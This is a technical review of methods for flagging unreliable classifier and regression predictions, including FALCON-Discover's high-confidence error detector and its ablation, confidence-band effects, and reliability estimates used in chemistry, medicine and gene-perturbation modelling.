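In some trained networks, each class's feature vectors bunch tightly around their average, and the averages line up with the final layer's weights. This pattern, called neural collapse, should make distance to the class average nearly interchangeable with confidence, which could explain why class distances are redundant. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found strong collapse in their convolutional networks and weak collapse in their transformers, but probability scores were best at detecting errors in both. Confidence can therefore beat distance without strong collapse.

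They also improved some distance scores by keeping the main directions of variation and discarding the rest, which is the opposite of what CANARY does. On convolutional networks, this improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. They wanted to detect unfamiliar images with distance alone, so class information was useful to them, whereas CANARY already gets it from confidence.

Comparing an image with its predicted class can help much more when the classifier has not learned from the labelled images used for the comparison. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". They averaged the feature vectors of 16 labelled images per class. For each new image, they then measured its similarity to the predicted class's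 average and added this to CLIP's confidence.

Over ten datasets, this raised the average AUROC from 0.822 to 0.847 with CLIP's image features, and to 0.870 with features from DINOv2. Similarity alone scored only 0.772 with the DINOv2 features, so the two cues provided different evidence. On ImageNet, the combination raised the AUROC from 0.810 to 0.834. This is far more than CANARY's average gain on any of its five main networks, although the classifiers and test conditions differ.

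The labelled images may be more useful for improving predictions than for flagging unreliable ones. When Dong and colleagues also used the class averages to choose the label, average accuracy over the ten datasets rose from 63.6% to 76.3%, but the AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.870 to 0.843. This fall is consistent with redundancy, since the classifier then uses the same evidence as the detector. However, the improved classifier also makes different errors, which could be harder to detect for other reasons.

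A second type of input may also help. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, studied networks that recognise actions from video and optical flow, which records movement between frames. On all four datasets, combined confidence was below the confidence from one input alone more often for errors than for correct predictions. They used this finding to change how the networks train, so it remains unclear how much the comparison would help detect an existing classifier's errors once its confidence is known.

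## What happened when all four cues were combined on tabular data?

In a July 2026 preprint, Cenacchi and colleagues report much larger gains on tables than anyone has found on images. Their detector, FALCON-Discover, uses all four cues. On one dataset it caught 73% of the high-confidence errors within a 20% review budget, while the best earlier method caught 11%. But their experiments suggest that most of the gain came from confidence and entropy, not from support, agreement or stability.

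### How FALCON-Discover scores a prediction

FALCON-Discover looks for wrong predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90. It computes ten signals for each prediction, in three groups:

- The certainty signals are confidence, margin and entropy.
- The local signals are the support score described earlier, neighbourhood purity, and agr_pred, which the preprint lists without a formula.
- The stability signals come from altered copies of the row, which FALCON-Discover makes by mixing in 10%, 20% or 30% of a nearby training row. They are the mean drift, the maximum drift, label stability and the variance of the copies' log-odds.

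Drift is the change in the model's probability for one fixed class. If *p*(x) is that probability for the original row and x′ is one of its *N* altered copies, then

mean drift = (1/*N*) Σ |*p*(x′) − *p*(x)|

maximum drift = the largest value of |*p*(x′) − *p*(x)|

The flip rate in the formulas below is 1 minus label stability.

Cenacchi and colleagues turn the signals into a ranking in three ways. The simplest is a stability score:

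stability score = 0.7 × mean drift + 0.3 × flip rate

The fixed score adds evidence from all four cues, with weights chosen by hand:

fixed score = 1.30 × confidence + 1.00 × mean drift + 0.80 × maximum drift + 1.00 × flip rate + 0.80 × (1 − support) + 0.70 × (1 − purity)

The learned ranker is a logistic model of all ten signals. Its target is 1 for a high-confidence error and 0 for every other prediction, including low-confidence errors. Cenacchi and colleagues kept it linear because a flexible model might find patterns that come more from the fitting than from the signals. They include the fixed score, a crude sum with untuned weights, for a similar reason. If it already finds the errors, the signals must be informative before any fitting.

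### Large gains on three datasets

The tests used seven public datasets with two classes each. Adult, for example, contains census records labelled by income, and Spambase contains emails labelled as spam or not. For each dataset, Cenacchi and colleagues compared seven types of classifier, including the boosted-tree methods XGBoost and CatBoost, and chose the one with the highest out-of-fold AUROC. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

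The comparison methods were raw confidence, four recalibrated versions of it, and Trust Score, which is a ratio of an example's distances to different classes. The method that did best on validation data was used as the baseline on test data. The table shows how many high-confidence errors were caught with a 20% review budget.

| Dataset | Baseline | Baseline capture | Best FALCON-Discover rule | Its capture | 95% interval for the gain |
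|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Trust Score | 0.108 | Learned | 0.728 | 0.582 to 0.762 |
| Bank Marketing | Trust Score | 0.212 | Learned | 0.740 | 0.393 to 0.612 |
| MiniBooNE | Trust Score | 0.314 | Learned | 0.669 | 0.279 to 0.440 |
| Magic Telescope | Beta calibration | 0.075 | Learned | 0.221 | 0.034 to 0.253 |
| Nomao | Trust Score | 0.654 | Stability | 0.728 | −0.047 to 0.234 |
| Spambase | Trust Score | 0.468 | Stability | 0.437 | −0.286 to 0.302 |
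| Phoneme | Isotonic calibration | 0.511 | Learned | 0.333 | −0.667 to 0.333 |

The gains in the first three rows are too large to be due to chance. On Adult, the test data contained an average of 117 high-confidence errors, and the reviewed fifth included 84 of them with the learned ranker and 11 with Trust Score. The AUROC for high-confidence errors rose from 0.525 to 0.847. The gains on these three datasets were also large when Cenacchi and colleagues changed the confidence threshold to 0.85 or 0.95.

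The other results are much weaker. On Magic Telescope, the capture of 0.221 is hardly better than the 0.20 expected from random review, and it falls within the range of 0.105 to 0.316 that covered 95% of random selections. Cenacchi and colleagues suggest that stronger classifiers already use the local structure in this dataset, citing a capture of 0.537 for SAINT, a neural network for tables. But the two captures refer to different sets of mistakes, because each classifier makes its own.

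On Spambase, the stability score had a better AUROC than Trust Score (0.762 against 0.691) but caught fewer errors within the budget. On Phoneme, the baseline did better on both measures. Cenacchi and colleagues treat Phoneme as a boundary case with too few high-confidence errors for a reliable result. That seems fair, since many of its reported capture values are multiples of one-twelfth, as four test sets with three errors each would produce.

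The preprint also gives different capture values for the same ranker in different tables, without explaining why. For the learned ranker on Adult, they are 0.718, 0.728 and 0.744, a discrepancy that matters little. On Magic Telescope, they are 0.221, 0.243 and 0.345, and only the last is clearly better than random review.

### The certainty signals did better alone

To find out which signals mattered, Cenacchi and colleagues refitted the learned ranker without some of them on the three datasets with the largest gains. The table lists the captures from highest mean to lowest.

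| Signals used | Adult | Bank Marketing | MiniBooNE | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only certainty | 0.780 | 0.822 | 0.788 | 0.797 |
| All except stability | 0.743 | 0.827 | 0.782 | 0.784 |
| All except support and agreement | 0.774 | 0.813 | 0.698 | 0.761 |
| All | 0.744 | 0.750 | 0.676 | 0.723 |
| All except certainty | 0.303 | 0.419 | 0.383 | 0.368 |
| Only support and agreement | 0.272 | 0.360 | 0.364 | 0.332 |
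| Only stability | 0.192 | 0.326 | 0.341 | 0.286 |

The ranker with only confidence, margin and entropy beat the full ranker on all three datasets. Based on the average number of high-confidence errors in each test set, it would have caught about 4 more errors on Adult, 7 more on Bank Marketing and 30 more on MiniBooNE. The extra cues therefore explain none of the advantage over Trust Score on the datasets where that advantage was largest.

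The reason the extra cues did harm is less clear. The fitting procedure maximises a weighted likelihood, not the number of errors in the top 20%, and seven more weights make it easier to fit chance patterns in the validation data. Adding distance as a cue alongside confidence and entropy made Gogulapati's image detector worse in much the same way.

Given the ablation, stronger mixing may only have made the stability signals less harmful, rather than useful. When Cenacchi and colleagues raised the mixing share from 5% to 30%, the average gain over the baseline rose from 0.425 to 0.542. On MiniBooNE, adding the gains to the baseline's 0.314 gives captures of about 0.49 at 5% and 0.73 at 30%, both below the 0.782 captured by the ranker without any stability signals.

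The scores with fixed weights did far worse than the learned ranker. On Adult, the fixed score captured 18.8% of the high-confidence errors, slightly less than the 20% expected from random review. It also fell below 20% on Magic Telescope and Phoneme, but beat random review on Bank Marketing (28.9%), MiniBooNE (33.1%) and Nomao (35.4%). The three results below 20% weaken the argument that a crude sum already exposes the errors.

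The stability score captured only 0.116 on Adult and 0.047 on Magic Telescope, which is worse than almost any random selection. This is probably because drift depends heavily on confidence. Increasing the log-odds by 0.4 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.60, but raises a probability of 0.95 only to 0.966. Ranking by drift therefore tends to put low-confidence predictions first, and these cannot be high-confidence errors.

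### The regions with the most errors looked ordinary

FALCON-Discover is meant to find places where confidence is high but local evidence is weak or predictions are unstable. Cenacchi and colleagues looked for them by clustering the predictions by their signals and identifying the cluster with the most high-confidence errors. On the Adult dataset, this cluster held 73.6% of the high-confidence errors, and the top two clusters together held 90.2%.

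The top cluster's profile was the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Its average support was 0.950 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its average instability was 0.008. Half the training rows have a support of exactly 1, and about 5% have 0. Average support across all rows would be about 0.73 if distances were spread evenly between those two groups, or about 0.80 if distances followed an exponential distribution. The cluster with the most dangerous errors therefore seems to be better supported than average. Bank Marketing had a similar profile, with support of 0.943 and instability of 0.007.

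These averages could hide weaker support among the errors in Adult's top cluster, because 96.8% of its predictions were correct and the few errors would barely change the average. The high share of correct predictions also means that the cluster is not very compact. It contained about 86 high-confidence errors and had an overall error rate of 3.2%, so it must have had at least about 2,700 predictions, or 31 for each high-confidence error.

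A more direct test would compare error rates among confident predictions. Cenacchi and colleagues define a suitable quantity, the conflict-amplification gap:

gap = P(high-confidence error | confident, weak local evidence, unstable) − P(high-confidence error | confident)

If 3% of a bank's confident predictions are wrong, but the error rate is 15% among confident predictions with weak support and high drift, the gap is 12 percentage points. A large gap in a group small enough to review would be good evidence for the hypothesis. The preprint uses the gap to explain when the method should work but reports no estimates of it.

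### How confidence and entropy can find the right band

The certainty-only ranker did far better than raw confidence, which captured 0.025 on Adult. It did so even though entropy and margin add no information to confidence when there are two classes. The following explanation is not in the preprint, but it uses only the preprint's definitions.

Sorting predictions by confidence, in either direction, cannot put those just above 0.90 first. The raw-confidence ranking's capture was below 0.09 on every dataset and zero on Nomao, so it probably started with the most confident predictions, which are nearly always right.

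Confidence and entropy each give such a one-way ranking, but a weighted sum of them need not. Let *c* be the confidence and let *a* and *b* be positive weights:

score = *a* × *c* + *b* × [−*c* ln *c* − (1 − *c*) ln(1 − *c*)]

The first term rises with confidence and the second falls. The slope of the score is

*a* − *b* × ln(*c*/(1 − *c*))

The score rises with confidence until the log-odds, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), equal *a*/*b*, and then falls. At a confidence of 0.90 the odds are 9 to 1, so the score peaks there when *a*/*b* is ln 9, or about 2.20. It peaks at 0.95 when *a*/*b* is ln 19, or about 2.94. The table shows the scores for both ratios with *b* = 1.

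| Confidence | Score with *a* = ln 9 | Score with *a* = ln 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.149 | 2.672 |
| 0.80 | 2.258 | 2.856 |
| 0.90 | 2.303 | 2.975 |
| 0.95 | 2.286 | 2.996 |
| 0.99 | 2.231 | 2.971 |
| 1.00 | 2.197 | 2.944 |

With the second ratio, the band from 0.90 to 0.99 ranks ahead of almost everything else. The margin doesn't change the argument, because for two classes it equals 2*c* − 1 and only adds to the weight on confidence. The logistic function doesn't change the order either. A ranker trained to recognise errors above 0.90 can therefore learn to select predictions within a band of confidence without using any local evidence.

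Selecting a band can catch a large share of the errors even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the bank has 10,000 predictions, half of them with confidences spread evenly from 0.90 to 1. A share 1 − *c* of the predictions with confidence *c* will be wrong, so this half contains about 250 errors. With a budget of 2,000 reviews, the officers can check every prediction from 0.90 to 0.94. About 8% of these are wrong, so they find 160 of the 250 errors, or 64%. If the number of predictions instead rises steadily from zero at 0.90 towards 1, they catch about 69%.

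These figures are close to what FALCON-Discover achieved on its best datasets, although the example involves no overconfidence. The real classifiers may not have been very overconfident either, because their expected calibration errors on the three datasets were between 0.004 and 0.011 after Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method.

None of the baselines had the same chance as the learned ranker to focus on predictions with confidence above 0.90. Trust Score is meant to find errors at any level of confidence. Jiang and colleagues note that recalibration methods typically use only the classifier's own scores and keep them in the same order. These methods aim for accurate probabilities, not for errors above 0.90. One of them still helped on Phoneme, where isotonic calibration captured 0.511 of the high-confidence errors and raw confidence captured 0.083, but that dataset has very few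 such errors. Cenacchi and colleagues also tested a learned failure predictor, but it captured none of Adult's high-confidence errors. If its target was errors in general, it probably filled the budget with predictions below 0.90. Changing the threshold to 0.85 or 0.95 does not make the comparison fairer, because only the learned ranker's target changes with the threshold.

### Earlier searches began at the threshold

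Research on high-confidence errors had dealt with this problem years earlier. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) searched for such errors only among predictions with confidence above 0.65. One of its baselines reviewed these predictions in order of increasing confidence.

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, compared this simple search with a more elaborate method by Bansal and Weld on three sets of texts and one of photographs. The simple search did better on all four, even by the measure that Bansal and Weld designed their method to maximise.

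Maurer and Bennette also argue that finding errors above a threshold is not evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated classifier will make some. They propose dividing the number of errors found by the number that the confidences imply:

standardised discovery ratio = errors found / Σ(1 − confidence), summed over the reviewed predictions

In the bank example, the officers find 160 errors and the confidences imply 160, so the ratio of found to implied errors is 1. A detector that uses real evidence of overconfidence should have a ratio well above 1. The preprint doesn't report this ratio for FALCON-Discover, which would distinguish between the two explanations for the large captures.

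Methods that use more than confidence can pass this test. Maurer and Bennette trained a classifier on cat and dog photographs that included no black cats, so it was overconfident mainly at confidences far above the threshold. Their method, which updates its estimate of where errors lie after each review, had a median ratio 1.6 times that of the simple search. On two of the text datasets, where overconfidence was greatest just above the threshold, the two methods were about equally efficient.

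### Why the fixed score ranks some errors too low

The fixed score cannot single out a band of confidence values, because its confidence term only rises. Purity creates a second problem, illustrated here with hypothetical values for a correct prediction and an error whose neighbours all have the other label.

| Term | Correct prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30 × confidence | 1.30 × 0.97 = 1.261 | 1.30 × 0.95 = 1.235 |
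| 1.00 × mean drift | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.80 × maximum drift | 0.80 × 0.03 = 0.024 | 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032 |
| 1.00 × flip rate | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 × (1 − support) | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.040 | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.040 |
| 0.70 × (1 − purity) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.335 | 1.327 |

A higher total means a more suspicious prediction, so the wrong prediction looks slightly safer than the correct one. Its drift is higher, but its higher confidence outweighs that. Its neighbours all share one label, but not the predicted one, so purity is 1 and adds nothing to the score. If neighbourhood agreement replaced purity, the last term would be 0.70 × (1 − 0) = 0.70 and the wrong prediction's total would rise to 2.027. The correct prediction's total would stay at 1.335 if its neighbours all have the predicted label.

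The score can also rank unstable low-confidence predictions above the high-confidence errors it is meant to find. Suppose another applicant has a confidence of 0.55, a mean drift of 0.10, a maximum drift of 0.20, a flip rate of 0.5, a support of 0.95 and a purity of 0.6. This prediction scores 1.795, well above both predictions in the table, although its confidence is too low for it to be a high-confidence error. Raising confidence from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.65 to the score, while a flip rate of 1 adds 1.00.

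Using agreement would fix the first problem but might not improve the results much. The learned ranker already had agr_pred, presumably a measure of agreement, and still did better without the support and agreement signals. Errors where the neighbours unanimously oppose the prediction may also be rare, since a classifier that fits its training data well will seldom contradict all the nearby labels.

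### Could the local cues still be useful?

Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge the ablation and argue that it supports their view. They note that the certainty-only ranker differs from raw confidence because it learns from labelled high-confidence errors. They take its success to show that these errors begin in the upper range of confidence, while support and stability help to explain and locate the errors and to transfer the findings to other datasets.

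The distinction between raw confidence and a trained ranker is correct. But errors with a confidence of at least 0.90 are in the upper range by definition, so finding them there is not evidence that the cues conflict. The cluster profiles would be a more persuasive account of why and where the errors occur if the clusters with the most errors had weak support or high instability.

The gains carried over to other classifiers. With three boosted-tree methods, the average gain in capture was 0.663 on Adult, 0.524 on Bank Marketing and 0.409 on MiniBooNE. A ranker that mainly selects a band of confidence would probably carry over too, because the band's definition doesn't depend on the classifier.

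Cenacchi and colleagues also use the signals to give some examples more weight when they recalibrate the classifier. On Adult, this lowered the expected calibration error from 0.006 to 0.004, but capture by the recalibrated confidence barely changed, from 0.022 to 0.024. The largest coefficient in the weighting formula is on known high-confidence errors, so it is hard to tell how much the local cues contributed.

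Their best argument for the local cues is that stability did better than the learned ranker on Nomao (0.728 against 0.561) and Spambase (0.437 against 0.279). They conclude that different cues matter on different datasets, and that one should judge the family of rankings as a whole. This is possible, but stability did not clearly beat Trust Score on either dataset, and the ablation of certainty signals did not include either one.

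There is also a simpler explanation for the stability results. If fewer than 20% of predictions on Nomao and Spambase had a confidence below 0.90, a general error detector would rank those first and leave some reviews for predictions just above the threshold. This would also explain why Trust Score and the learned failure predictor did well on these two datasets. The failure predictor captured 0.573 on Nomao and 0.410 on Spambase, compared with zero on Adult. Ranking predictions by increasing confidence from 0.90 upwards would show whether stability adds anything.

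A better measure of stability would remove its dependence on confidence. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, do this for numerical tables. They find how far they must move each row to change its label, then fit a curve that predicts this distance from confidence. The score is the difference:

score = distance needed − distance expected at this confidence

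The predictions with the lowest scores go to review first. Suppose two applicants both have a confidence of 0.95, and similar predictions usually need a change of 0.30 in the bank's scaled columns to flip. An applicant who needs a change of only 0.12 scores −0.18, and one who needs 0.35 scores 0.05, so the first applicant is reviewed first. Calculating the scores doesn't require true labels. Bennette and colleagues report that the method found more errors than the confidences implied and did better than competing searches. This suggests that stability can help on tabular data when the comparison accounts for confidence.

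## What have detectors in medicine, chemistry and other tabular work found?

FALCON-Discover's use of both neighbours and sensitivity has precedents almost twenty years old. In a review of reliability estimates for single predictions, Bosnić and Kononenko (2009) traced their methods to research on altering training data, learning from unlabelled examples, and sensitivity analysis. They worked mainly on regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. Most regression models don't output a confidence value, so the size of an error has to be estimated another way.

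### Estimating the error of a single number

Suppose the bank also uses a model to value the houses that secure its mortgages, and it values one house at £200,000. Bosnić and Kononenko (2010), in *Automatic selection of reliability estimates for individual regression predictions*, describe nine estimates of the likely error, built on five ideas:

- Density is a measure of local support. The estimate is the inverse of the training data's density around the house.
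- Neighbour error is the difference between the prediction and the average price of the nearest houses. If those sold for £230,000 on average, it is £30,000. This is the closest equivalent to neighbourhood agreement, and its sign also suggests whether the valuation is too high or too low.
- Local cross-validation leaves out each neighbouring house in turn, predicts its price from the other neighbours, and averages the errors.
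- Bagging variance is the variance of the predictions from many models (50 in these tests), each trained on a different random resample of the data.
- Sensitivity analysis adds the house itself to the training data with an altered price, retrains the model, and measures how far the prediction moves.

The documentation for Orange, an open-source data-mining package that includes these estimates, defines the altered price as the original prediction plus a fraction ε of the range of training prices. If the original prediction is £200,000 and training prices run from £100,000 to £600,000, ε = 0.1 gives an altered price of £250,000 and ε = −0.1 gives £150,000. If the two retrained models then predict £215,000 and £190,000, the £25,000 gap between them indicates how easily one example can change the model's prediction. The two predictions have moved by +£15,000 and −£10,000 from the original, and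 the average of these movements, £2,500, estimates local bias.

Like robustness quantification, sensitivity analysis keeps the input fixed and alters the model. It probably overlaps with local support, because one more example should matter less where the model already has many. In *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, Schulam and Saria (2019) similarly ask how much a trained model's prediction would change if its training data had been different.

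### Did combining or selecting estimates help?

Bosnić and Kononenko also averaged bagging variance and neighbour error into a combined estimate called BVCK. The units of the labels affect which of the two dominates the average. If the 50 valuations have a standard deviation of £10,000, their variance is 100 million in squared pounds, far larger than a neighbour error of £30,000. In units of £100,000, the same two values are 0.01 and 0.3, so neighbour error dominates. Developers who use this combination should standardise the labels first.

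They tested the estimates on 28 small datasets with eight kinds of regression model, for a total of 224 tests. An estimate succeeded in a test if it had a statistically significant positive correlation with the model's errors. BVCK succeeded most often, in 54% of tests, followed by bagging variance and then neighbour error. Density did not do especially well with any kind of model.

BVCK beat bagging variance, which suggests that neighbours provide some information that disagreement between models does not. The count of successes is only a rough measure of how much, because significance depends on the size of the dataset. To pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in the smallest dataset, which has 20 examples, but only about 0.11 in the largest, which has 294.

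The dataset mattered more than the choice of estimate. Averaged over all nine estimates and eight models, the success rate was 81% on data about computer performance and 1% on data about brain size. Bosnić and Kononenko therefore tried choosing an estimate for each problem. One method used a decision tree trained on other problems to predict which estimate would suit a given kind of data and model. It succeeded in 57% of tests, barely better than always using BVCK.

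The other method, internal cross-validation, splits the problem's own data into parts and picks the estimate with the highest average correlation with the errors. It succeeded in 73% of tests, but Bosnić and Kononenko ran it on only 15 of the 28 datasets because it was slow. Those 15 were not easier than the rest, since the nine estimates had an average success rate of 37% on them, compared with 40% on all 28.

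The 73% rate is close to the best possible. At least one of the nine estimates succeeded in 94 of the 120 tests on those datasets, so choosing the right estimate every time would have raised the rate only to 78%. It is unclear from the description of the method whether selection and testing used separate examples. If they overlapped, the 73% is too high, just as the best of ten detectors looks better than it is on the data used to pick it.

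They also tried the estimates on 1,035 breast cancer patients in Ljubljana, with a model that predicted when the cancer would return. Only BVCK correlated significantly with the errors, and both selection methods chose it. This is encouraging, but it is one application. In an example in Orange's documentation, which uses a nearest-neighbour model on a prostate dataset, BVCK's correlation with the errors was only 0.06. One of the ten estimates there was significant at the 5% level, but ten independent tests would produce at least one such result by luck about 40% of the time.

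### Similarity and tree disagreement in chemistry

Chemists call the region where a model's predictions can be trusted its applicability domain. Their models typically predict a molecule's biological activity from its structure. In *Three Useful Dimensions for Domain Applicability in QSAR Models Using Random Forest*, Sheridan (2012) combined three measures: similarity to the nearest training molecule, disagreement among the trees of a random forest, and the predicted activity itself. The last measure helps because some ranges of activity are easier to predict than others.

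Sheridan sorted cross-validated predictions into a grid by three measures and recorded the typical error in each cell. The estimated error for a new molecule is the typical error of the cell it falls in. The three measures together separated accurate from inaccurate predictions much better than any one did. Unlike a weighted sum, a grid allows similarity to matter a lot when the trees disagree and hardly at all when they agree. But five levels of each measure make 125 cells, and many will contain few molecules.

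In a 2013 follow-up on ten datasets, Sheridan trained a second random forest to predict the first one's errors from seven measures. Tree disagreement and predicted activity were enough, and similarity, a measure of local support, added little to them. In 2015, Sheridan found that similarity mattered more when the training molecules were much alike, as in a single chemical series.

The reliability-density neighbourhood of Aniceto and colleagues (2016) gives each training molecule its own region of trust. The region depends on how densely other molecules surround that molecule, how large the model's error on it is, and how consistently an ensemble predicts it. As they widened the regions, the molecules added later tended to have less accurate predictions. This shows that the combined measure tends to rank predictions by accuracy, but not how much density contributes beyond the ensemble's disagreement.

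### Density and local fit in medicine

Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, trust a clinical prediction only if the patient resembles the training data (the density principle) and the model has done well on the most similar patients (the local fit principle).

For density, they find the training examples that mark the border of each class in every column and compute

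density reliability = 1 − (columns outside the border)/(all columns)

A patient who falls outside the border in two of ten columns scores 0.8. Because the formula checks one column at a time, it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. For local fit, the method computes the model's accuracy, or a similar measure, on the *k* nearest training or validation examples and compares it with a threshold the user chooses.

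Local fit is different from neighbourhood agreement. Suppose the bank's model predicts "repaid" for an applicant. It classified the applicant's ten nearest neighbours correctly, but seven of them defaulted. Local fit is perfect, but agreement is only 0.3. Held-out neighbours are the safer choice for measuring local fit, as they are for agreement.

Nicora and colleagues designed two comparisons between the two checks and the uncertainty of a random forest. One used simulated data, and the other used intensive care records to predict deaths in hospital. Neither comparison combined the checks with the forest's uncertainty.

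The simulated data show that local fit, like confidence, can mislead when class frequencies change. In the population, 80% of cases belonged to one class, but the training and validation sets had equal numbers from each. In a region where the two classes are equally common in the validation set, local accuracy would be about 50% for either prediction. In the same region of the population, predicting the common class would be right 80% of the time, and predicting the other class only 20%.

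Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *RelAI*, turned pointwise reliability checks into a software package and applied it to patients with multiple sclerosis. The predictions it marked as reliable were more accurate than the rest. Confident predictions are usually more accurate too, so this result alone doesn't show that the package adds information beyond confidence. On synthetic data, it found unreliable predictions better than alternative approaches did. In the patient data, reliability was associated with sex, place of residence and eye symptoms, so a hospital using the checks might send some groups for review more often than others.

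*Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2024) proposes distrust measures that flag a prediction when the training data contain few similar cases or when the labels of nearby cases vary a lot. The measures don't use the model's output and therefore work with any model but, like neighbourhood purity, they can't show that nearby cases contradict the prediction.

### Crossing model agreement with stability

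Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026), in *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, ask whether several equally good models agree on a case, and whether their predictions hold for similar cases. RAD works in three steps:

1. Train 25 decision trees with the same settings, each on a different random resample of the training data.
2. Make 99 altered copies of the input. Each copy lies at a random point on the line between the input and one of its ten nearest training examples.
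3. Collect the predictions of all 25 trees for all 100 versions, and compute one score for agreement between trees and another for agreement between versions.

Both scores use Gwet's AC1, which corrects for agreement by chance:

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement between trees is the share of pairs of trees that give the same label, averaged over the versions. Observed agreement between versions is the share of pairs of versions that get the same label, averaged over the trees. With two classes, chance agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of all 2,500 predictions that are "repaid". The table shows four hypothetical applicants.

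| Predictions | Agreement between trees | Agreement between versions | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trees predict "repaid" for every version | 1.00 | 1.00 | None: the prediction is robust |
| 15 trees always predict "repaid", 10 always predict "defaulted" | 0.04 | 1.00 | The trees place the boundary differently |
| All trees switch to "defaulted" for the same 30 versions | 1.00 | 0.27 | A shared boundary runs close to the applicant |
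| Each tree predicts "repaid" for a random 60% of versions | About 0.08 | About 0.08 | Both |

Singh and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 or more as high. They suggest that the second applicant's region needs more labelled data, while the third may need better features or a human decision. This diagnosis is useful, and a single confidence value can't provide it. However, a copy can lie almost on top of a neighbour, so the second score measures both stability under small changes and whether the trees give the neighbours the same label.

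According to Singh and colleagues, predictions with two high scores were right 91% of the time on average, while the others were right about as often as chance. They don't break these figures down by dataset. Predictions on which the trees are almost evenly split should be close to chance anyway, so the contrast alone doesn't show that the second score helps. Showing that would require flagging the same number of predictions by tree agreement alone and comparing their accuracy.

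A separate experiment comes closer to this. Singh and colleagues made predictions with a single tuned tree and rejected them in order, starting with the least reliable. They averaged the accuracy of the remaining predictions over all levels of coverage, so a higher score is better. The entropy baseline uses the class probabilities of individual trees. The table shows six of the 17 real datasets.

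| Dataset | Random order | Entropy | Agreement of the 25 trees on the original input | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.814 | 0.857 |
| Heart failure | 0.835 | 0.798 | 0.806 | 0.901 |
| Rice varieties | 0.917 | 0.912 | 0.922 | 0.988 |
| Magic Telescope | 0.826 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.934 |
| Wine quality | 0.591 | 0.598 | 0.780 | 0.711 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.862 | 0.803 | 0.965 | 0.910 |

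RAD was significantly better than entropy, but the entropy of a single tree is a weak baseline. RAD did better than the agreement of the 25 trees on the original input on 11 of the 17 datasets and worse on six, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. So it is not yet clear that the altered copies help enough to justify making 100 times as many predictions.

Tied scores in the 25-tree vote may explain some of RAD's wins over it. With two classes, 25 trees can split in only 13 ways (from 13–12 to 25–0), and most inputs probably get a unanimous vote. RAD can separate those inputs because it has 2,500 predictions for each. It is still surprising that the vote did no better than a random order on credit card default and heart failure. A stronger baseline would average the trees' probabilities, which produces far fewer ties.

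Singh and colleagues argue that the two scores carry independent information because their correlation was close to zero among ambiguous cases (−0.23 on synthetic data and 0.17 on real data). Over all cases, the correlation was 0.61. But they define an ambiguous case as one where at least one score is low, and this selection itself lowers the correlation, because if one score is high in this group, the other must be low. Even if the two scores were independent, they might not both help to find errors.

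RAD also doesn't use the label it is meant to check. The tuned tree that makes the predictions is not one of the 25, so if it predicts "repaid" and all 25 trees predict "defaulted" for every version, both scores are 1 and RAD ranks the prediction among the most reliable. Measuring the share of the 2,500 predictions that match the tuned tree's label would fix this without requiring more predictions.

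### Distance between predicted and known responses

*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict how the activity of 2,000 genes in cells will change after an intervention, such as suppressing one gene in a laboratory. "Perturbation" here means that intervention, not a small change to a model's input. Zhang and colleagues measure each prediction's accuracy by the correlation, across genes, between the predicted and observed changes.

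Their reliability score is the cosine distance from the predicted response to the nearest response in the training data. Cosine distance compares the pattern of the changes and ignores their overall size. If a model predicts changes of 1 and 2 in two genes, and a known intervention produced changes of 2 and 4, the distance is 0. If the known changes were 2 and −1, the distance would be 1.

The score therefore measures support for the model's output. Zhang and colleagues also tested the more familiar approach, which measures distance between inputs. They compared the model's internal representations of the interventions, and the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.48 lower on average.

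The tests covered three versions of the model on four human cell lines, with about 1,000 new interventions per cell line. The average rank correlation between distance and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.81, with smaller distances going with higher accuracy. Using the true response instead of the predicted one would have raised this only to 0.88, and the true response is unknown until someone runs the experiment. In the median case, average accuracy was 0.86 for the 5% of predictions with the smallest distances and 0.61 when half were accepted.

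Zhang and colleagues link this pattern to one layer of the model. When they restricted the layer's 328-dimensional output to at most 32 directions estimated from the training data, accuracy hardly changed. The model is likely to predict poorly any response that depends on other directions. This explanation may not apply to other kinds of model, although the score also worked to some extent on one with a different design.

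The size of the predicted response is a natural baseline, because larger predicted responses tend to be more accurate. Size alone had an average rank correlation of 0.73, and the difference from 0.81 was not quite significant (*p* = 0.055). But distance adds information to size. Within five groups of predictions of similar size, the median correlation between distance and accuracy ranged from 0.40 for the smallest responses to 0.73 for the largest. This is the same kind of test as measuring a cue within narrow bins of confidence.

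The cell line RPE1 was an exception, where size was the better score for all three versions of the model and distance lost most of its value among predictions of similar size. The other scores compared also came from the prediction and the training responses, and none of them measured disagreement between separately trained models. The variance of a small ensemble might therefore do as well as distance, or make it redundant, just as tree disagreement made similarity redundant in much of Sheridan's work.

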